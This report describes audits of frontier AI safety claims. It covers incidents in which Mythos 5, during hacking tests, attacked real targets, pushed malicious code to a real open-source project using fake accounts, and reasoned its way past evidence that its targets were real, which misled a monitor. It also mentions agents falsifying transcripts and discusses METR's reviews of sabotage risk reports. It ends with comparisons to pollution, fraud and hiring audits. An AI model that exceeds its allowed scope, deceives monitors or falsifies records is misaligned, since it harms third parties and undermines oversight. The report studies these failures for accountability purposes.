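The first row is the strongest evidence against the July reading. The model became eight times as likely to acknowledge that its target might be real, but its conduct did not change. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Only unambiguous information had much effect, and the effect of a reminder faded within a few turns.

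Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the items as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated 1% of them as signs of a real system and 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed whether the rest were real or simulated.

That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about every item, while the original model commented only when it chose to. The people who set the test had also falsely told the original model, in its instructions, that it had no internet access, which gave it some of its confidence. The copies saw the evidence without that context. The edited transcripts don't have this weakness, because every version came with the same instructions.

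Rerunning a transcript can also show that a model deserves less credit than the transcript alone suggests. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the same point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic notes that it might have stopped later, but the original outcome was at least partly luck. In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had known all along that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic had therefore given a single explanation in July for three rather different failures.

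In these reruns, the model resumes partway through its misconduct, so it may simply be continuing what the transcript shows it doing. The simulated tools also may not behave like real ones. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions more than any single rate, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect all versions alike. Tools that read the model's internal activity weakly supported the rerun results, but these tools sometimes produce false explanations.

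Asking the model directly was even less reliable. 27% of Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

The model's reasoning also misled an AI monitor when Anthropic tested its monitoring systems on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor, which reads written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. METR's analysts had shown a similar sympathy for the agents they studied. An auditor could guard against this by having one judge read only the actions and another read both the actions and the reasoning, then examining the cases where they disagree.

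Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None had included a hacking exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. The revised account is still a developer's assessment of its own models, although Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is wider access than the three investigators had at OpenAI.

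### Two analyses of the UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute's incident also involved Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise in July, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its cyber safeguards, a configuration it uses to measure raw ability.

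The institute was more careful in August than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The institute and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis on October 23.

When an agent's transcript grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and works from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), working for the institute, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 simulated turns or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

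After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

In Anthropic's own incident, one plain statement had been enough to stop the model from taking its original route. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic inserted its statement in the most recent tool output, while the institute's additions were inside a longer summary. Anthropic had found that a reminder works much better when it is the last thing the model reads. The incidents were different, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

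Anthropic used a similar method to analyse the UK incident and reached a similar view of Mythos 5. It reran the transcript from one point with several models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had argued in September, with some experimental support, that changes to its training had probably reduced biased reasoning. The institute doesn't think its own results can distinguish between the two explanations.

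The doubts come from a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models suspected one much more often. Their lower rates may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

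A model can also get a clean result for reasons that don't show it is safe. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but in their reasoning GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly concluded that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. An auditor who looked only at the rates would have treated the two models as equally safe.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although people who use AI coding tools have such files too. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model tested. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion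 that the maintainer was simulated.

This one-sidedness is suggestive, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they drew up the list, and weak arguments are easier to notice when they support the wrong answer. Reviewers who didn't know whether the maintainer was real could have judged the arguments instead. The wording of the questions also affected the results. Six of seven models attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the evidence of a mismatch was clear for only three.

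Both organisations had a stake in the findings, since the institute was investigating an accident in its own test and Anthropic its own product. The institute's report concentrates on the model's conduct and leaves the security of the test to separate work. Anthropic maintained that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may well be true of its live monitors, which reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's earlier incidents, but the monitor that checks the model's reasoning afterwards missed one of them.

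The two teams also shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for a further review.

### Why the cases don't give error rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. Auditors now know that agents can falsify a transcript during a routine test, that a search can miss the most important records, and that a model's explanation can mislead both its developer and an AI monitor. They can design audits to account for these failures, whether or not they are common.

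These cases are weak evidence of how common such incidents are. The 7% figure for falsified transcripts applies to agents that had used the message board, where methods of tampering circulated. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in those experiments never found the board.

Comparisons between models are just as risky. The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News points out that most of these came from a few connected chains of behaviour by one agent, and that the institute has not established that it tested the two models under the same conditions. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with a confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This rate applies only to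 similar exercises, with open internet access and no cyber safeguards, and it doesn't measure how often an audit would have detected the actions.

An audit that missed an incident looks the same as one that had nothing to find, so estimating how often audits fail would require rechecking audits that found nothing. These cases came to light less systematically. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who said that Anthropic found its incidents because it started looking and that nobody knows how widespread such attacks are.

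The UK institute has since searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators could estimate how many incidents a search like this misses by hiding altered copies of known incidents among the records. If the search found all of 60 independent copies, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of incidents like those.

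## Outside reviews of developers' safety claims

Some audits start from a developer's argument instead of a set of transcripts. The developer collects evidence about its models, explains why it thinks the risk is low and gives a rating. An outside reviewer then checks whether the evidence is sound and supports the rating. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

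### How a review of an argument works

The first of Anthropic's arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It relied on three main claims about Claude Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic applied these claims to nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

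METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the claims separately for the strength of the reasoning, the completeness of the information, and whether METR agreed. For example, Anthropic treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was hardly evidence at all, but still agreed that the model was unreliable at complex tasks.

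A reviewer must also rely on facts that only the developer knows. METR therefore gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability and that none had penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

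### Five reviews of one developer

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating and with its assessment of all nine routes to sabotage. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests could miss a model that had learned not to mention bad aims in its written reasoning, or one that recognised a test without reasoning about it in words. METR considered such behaviour unlikely in Opus 4 because of its limited abilities. It also found the auditing games that Anthropic cited unconvincing, because catching a broad and easily triggered planted fault is little evidence that an auditor would catch a subtle one.

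Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details in a follow-up question, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and came out in March. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because of the evaluation awareness and missed misbehaviour it had noted.

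METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR's confidence in the rating also depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

One of Anthropic's experiments tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological faults and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

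Anthropic revised this report during the process, so METR reviewed both versions and recommends that readers start with its review of the original. A reader who saw only the review of the corrected version would underestimate how many problems Anthropic's own checks had missed.

METR's most critical verdict came in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied on another employee survey, which had too few respondents and too few answer options, and had counted one missing response as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it completely.

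METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

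In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

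METR had much more access for the review published in November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

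METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for it. Five days later, in an amended S-1 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not accept that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

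### Whether the reviews detect overstatement

METR agreed with the overall risk rating in all five reviews. This could mean that reviewers who depend on a developer's goodwill will always agree in the end, or that the ratings were correct.

A year without a catastrophe cannot settle the dispute, because both sides would expect such a year. Suppose Anthropic's rating implies a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, but the true chance might be 5%. An uneventful year would have a probability of 99% if Anthropic's figure is right and 95% if the higher one is. Five uneventful years in a row would be only about 1.2 times as likely at a 1% yearly chance as at 5%.

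The smaller claims in the reports are easier to check, and outside review helped show that some of the evidence for them was wrong or incomplete. Questions from METR led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure. METR also noticed the miscounted survey response and found misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. Its objection in May about partial automation looks well judged too, since by November METR had measured a large acceleration without full automation.

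Nobody knows how many errors METR missed, so these successes do not show what share of errors its reviews catch. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had effectively used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. METR has acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

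A developer can also mislead a reviewer without meaning to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A reviewer who relied on Anthropic's earlier documents would have repeated the company's mistake. Preparing for a review can help a developer find such errors. Anthropic found a fourth hacking incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

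METR several times agreed with a developer's safety claim because of evidence other than the developer's argument. In March it gave weight to weeks of public use, in May to its own tests, and in October mainly to the models' limited abilities. These are sensible reasons to think the models were safe, but they do little to support the reports themselves. They also become less reassuring as models become more capable, and a reviewer working before a model's release cannot cite weeks of safe public use.

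A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may also overlook a threat that the argument leaves out. METR did notice some omissions. In March, for instance, it pointed out that Anthropic's assessment assumed that no other major AI developer used Claude models at scale with weaker safeguards. It is safer for the outsider to write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could therefore choose the threats and the structure of the argument, though it still needed the companies' information.

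### Who pays and who sets the scope

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. It takes no money from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access.

Staff can also have personal reasons to avoid a conflict with a developer. During the acceleration study, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of the report, who declined. Under METR's updated policy, anyone in that position must now withdraw from the project. METR told readers about the offer and said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, according to Mother Jones. It had also acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove their influence.

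Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads its evaluation work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators work embedded in a developer, as outsiders with some of the access an employee would have. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

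In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that a single evaluation contract may not make it dependent, but its joint business with Anthropic gives it more to lose from a damaging report. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one, because its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices and on its hardware. Anthropic accepts that funding standards are unsettled and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

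Control over scope can affect a review as much as money does. Anthropic chose which sections of its reports METR would review, and OpenAI excluded the adequacy of its safeguards from the Hugging Face investigation. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system for agents and had found weaknesses.

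On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
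- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model learned from rewards for successful work. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will monitor training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

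OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. As thezvi points out, the November agreements fall well short of that. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI notes that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

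A narrow scope lets an assessor examine one training run thoroughly in a few weeks, and lets METR set its own priorities within the run. But readers may mistake a favourable answer to a narrow question for approval of the company. A review of the largest training run can't show whether OpenAI would delay a release if the results were bad.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier also get access similar to an employee's, and METR is the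 only one so far.

Anthropic can require redactions from METR's embedded team only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. The table compares these terms with those of other reviews.

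| Review | Developer's control over publication | Can the reviewer say that a redaction mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's sabotage review, October 2025 | Checked the text under a nondisclosure agreement; changed nothing | Yes |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Could veto or redact; did neither | The question did not arise |
| METR's automated-research review, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | Yes |
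| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories | Yes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Must approve publication | Only with approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |

The misalignment review shows that a developer with a veto may still allow criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check and made only minor changes to wording and method. But one published review is weak evidence about the effect of a veto, because the public might never hear of a review that a developer blocked.

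Apollo's agreement also bars its assessors from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

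Employees may also hesitate to speak. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the new agreements, saying the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they had shared information during outside safety work, and thezvi warns that the dismissals could discourage other staff from being open with assessors. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews, which would reduce this problem if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

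### Reasons for secrecy

Developers give two main reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a solution because they can study the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions.

METR has accepted many redactions on these grounds. In March 2026 it reviewed five passages that Anthropic had removed from the sabotage report, and concluded that disclosing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought that Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage, and that the label on another should have mentioned operational security as well as public safety.

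The November study of acceleration was a harder case, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. When a UK House of Commons committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

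Anthropic has some reason to redact a report that reveals how to speed up AI research, since publishing it could increase the risk it warns about. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive decided a particular redaction. METR has the right to say that a redaction mattered, so readers can learn where the public evidence is limited, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

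Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. On Cotra's view, even an honest auditor with full access is a poor substitute for published evidence, because other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what a good audit would require.

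METR itself made a more modest proposal in October, asking developers to allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

Developers can also withhold evidence by summarising it, which, unlike a marked redaction, may not show readers that something is missing. The report that METR criticised in May contained no marked redactions but relied heavily on summaries of internal tests, monitoring and the employee survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

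### Laws and pledges

In September 2026, NPR found no law requiring third-party evaluation. Two months later, Mother Jones described audit requirements as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, but found that evaluators' access still depended on company policy.

According to Anthropic, the developers made their September pledge to use outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The pledge is voluntary, and companies have carried it out in very different ways. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, even though they give assessors much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

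Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed going further in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was less demanding in one respect, because it would not have required evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Unless the law requires a licence or some other test of auditors' competence and independence, a developer could meet a legal duty to hire an auditor by choosing a lenient one.

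## How often auditors catch misrepresentation

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit. The factories picked and paid their own auditors, so they could choose lenient ones. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that measured how truthful auditors' reports were under this system and under a reformed one. The trial is the strongest causal evidence on what makes third-party auditors report honestly.

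### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could choose among auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor get work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

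The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

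Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect checks. The table compares the two systems using approximate figures calculated from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
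| Overstatement, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, 44% of the repeat readings broke the limit, but only about 15% of the auditors' readings did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they reported only about 35% of violations. Under the reformed system, the same calculation gives about 86%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A result slightly below the limit satisfies the law and attracts less attention than a very low one. The reform reduced this clustering, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in that range, compared with 14% in the repeats.

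Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with the repeat measurements, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant, because there was less data. Still, the result suggests that the reform worked mainly by changing how firms behaved rather than by attracting more honest ones.

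The reform also affected the plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, because a few readings under the old system were extremely high. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

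The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up. Audits of AI systems often lack such consequences. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies, as well as audits by journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some AI audits led to the desired accountability.

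### Changes that came as a package

The reformed system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements at the same time, and added accuracy bonuses in the second year. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee without doing a better audit. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep winning work even with occasional checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

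Evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. But the bonuses began for every auditor in the reformed system at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. There are also tentative signs that auditors at old-system plants became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of the auditors' other clients, presumably because the auditors realised it could happen again.

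Copying only one part of this reform for AI audits could give disappointing results. Pooled funding, which Anthropic has suggested for the long term, corresponds to the central payment. On its own, it would not stop a developer from choosing its evaluator, and nobody would repeat the evaluator's tests.

The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade, for example if the people who repeat the measurements started colluding with the auditors.

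### Frauds that financial auditors uncover

Auditors of company accounts have a longer record, though at first it looks poor. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. External auditors were the first to detect 2% of these frauds, compared with 43% for tips, 15% for internal auditors and 13% for management reviews. Yet 83% of the victim organisations had external audits of their accounts. Even if all the external auditors' discoveries were at these organisations, the auditors were the first to detect only about 2.4% of the frauds there.

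That figure doesn't measure sensitivity. The report includes only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, so the external auditors' share of all frauds must be lower. But the figures also record only who noticed a fraud first, so they don't count an auditor who confirmed one after an employee's tip.

External auditors mainly check whether the accounts as a whole are materially accurate, and a theft can be too small to affect that. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, while 6% involved false financial statements, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. The frauds that external auditors did find had a median loss more than twice that of frauds exposed by tips.

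The 2% figure also leaves out deterrence. Porte Brown, an accounting firm, notes that expecting to be caught is often enough to dissuade people. Suppose 100 employees would steal if nobody audited the accounts. The prospect of an audit deters 50, and the other 50 steal and are all caught, one of them first by the auditor. The auditor's share of detections is 2%, but the audit has prevented half of the thefts. The 50 deterred employees are an invented number, and the real number can't be worked out from a collection of known frauds.

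Among fraud victims, the median loss was $100,000 with an external audit and $150,000 without one, and the frauds lasted 12 and 15 months respectively. Surprise audits were associated with larger differences, with a median loss of $74,000 against $149,000 and a typical duration of 8 months against 16. These differences may have other causes, because 91% of the larger organisations had an external audit, compared with 51% of those with fewer than 100 employees, and large organisations also had many other safeguards.

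More than half of the tips came from employees. An auditor who studies only an AI developer's models and documents would have no access to the source that exposes the most fraud elsewhere. Agreements that limit which staff an evaluator may speak to, or what the evaluator may publish from those conversations, could therefore make misrepresentation considerably harder to expose.

### Why interviews are weak evidence

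An auditor who does speak to employees still has to decide whether to believe them. People are poor at this without other evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% typically expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truthful statements.

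In audit terms, that is a sensitivity of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%. If an auditor with those rates heard 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, they would flag about 24 lies and 370 truthful statements, so only 6% of the flags would be correct. The experiments nearly always used equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses them taking this into account. People tend to believe what they hear, which works better when most statements are true but also lets some lies go undetected.

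Experience doesn't seem to help. In later work by the same two researchers, experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. The best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score luck alone would have produced among so many people.

However, these experiments resemble only a small part of an auditor's work. The judges had a brief encounter with a stranger and decided on the spot. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had received training, knew the speaker or could use systematic aids. An auditor can take a statement away and compare it with records. If an engineer says that the company ran a safety test on every version of a model, the auditor can ask for the dated results and count them, without relying much on the engineer's manner. Interviews are still useful because they produce specific claims to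 check, and because employees interviewed separately may contradict each other.

Documents can also be false. In ACFE's cases, 39% of fraudsters created fraudulent paper documents and 33% altered real ones. For electronic files, 28% created fraudulent ones and 28% altered real ones. Only 11% did not try to conceal the fraud. Comparing a statement with a document therefore helps most when the person who made the statement could not have changed the document. In Gujarat, the colleges met this condition by taking their own samples.

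### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

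For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found published audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that employers have wide discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

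*Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to establish an effective auditing system. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers largely settled these questions themselves.

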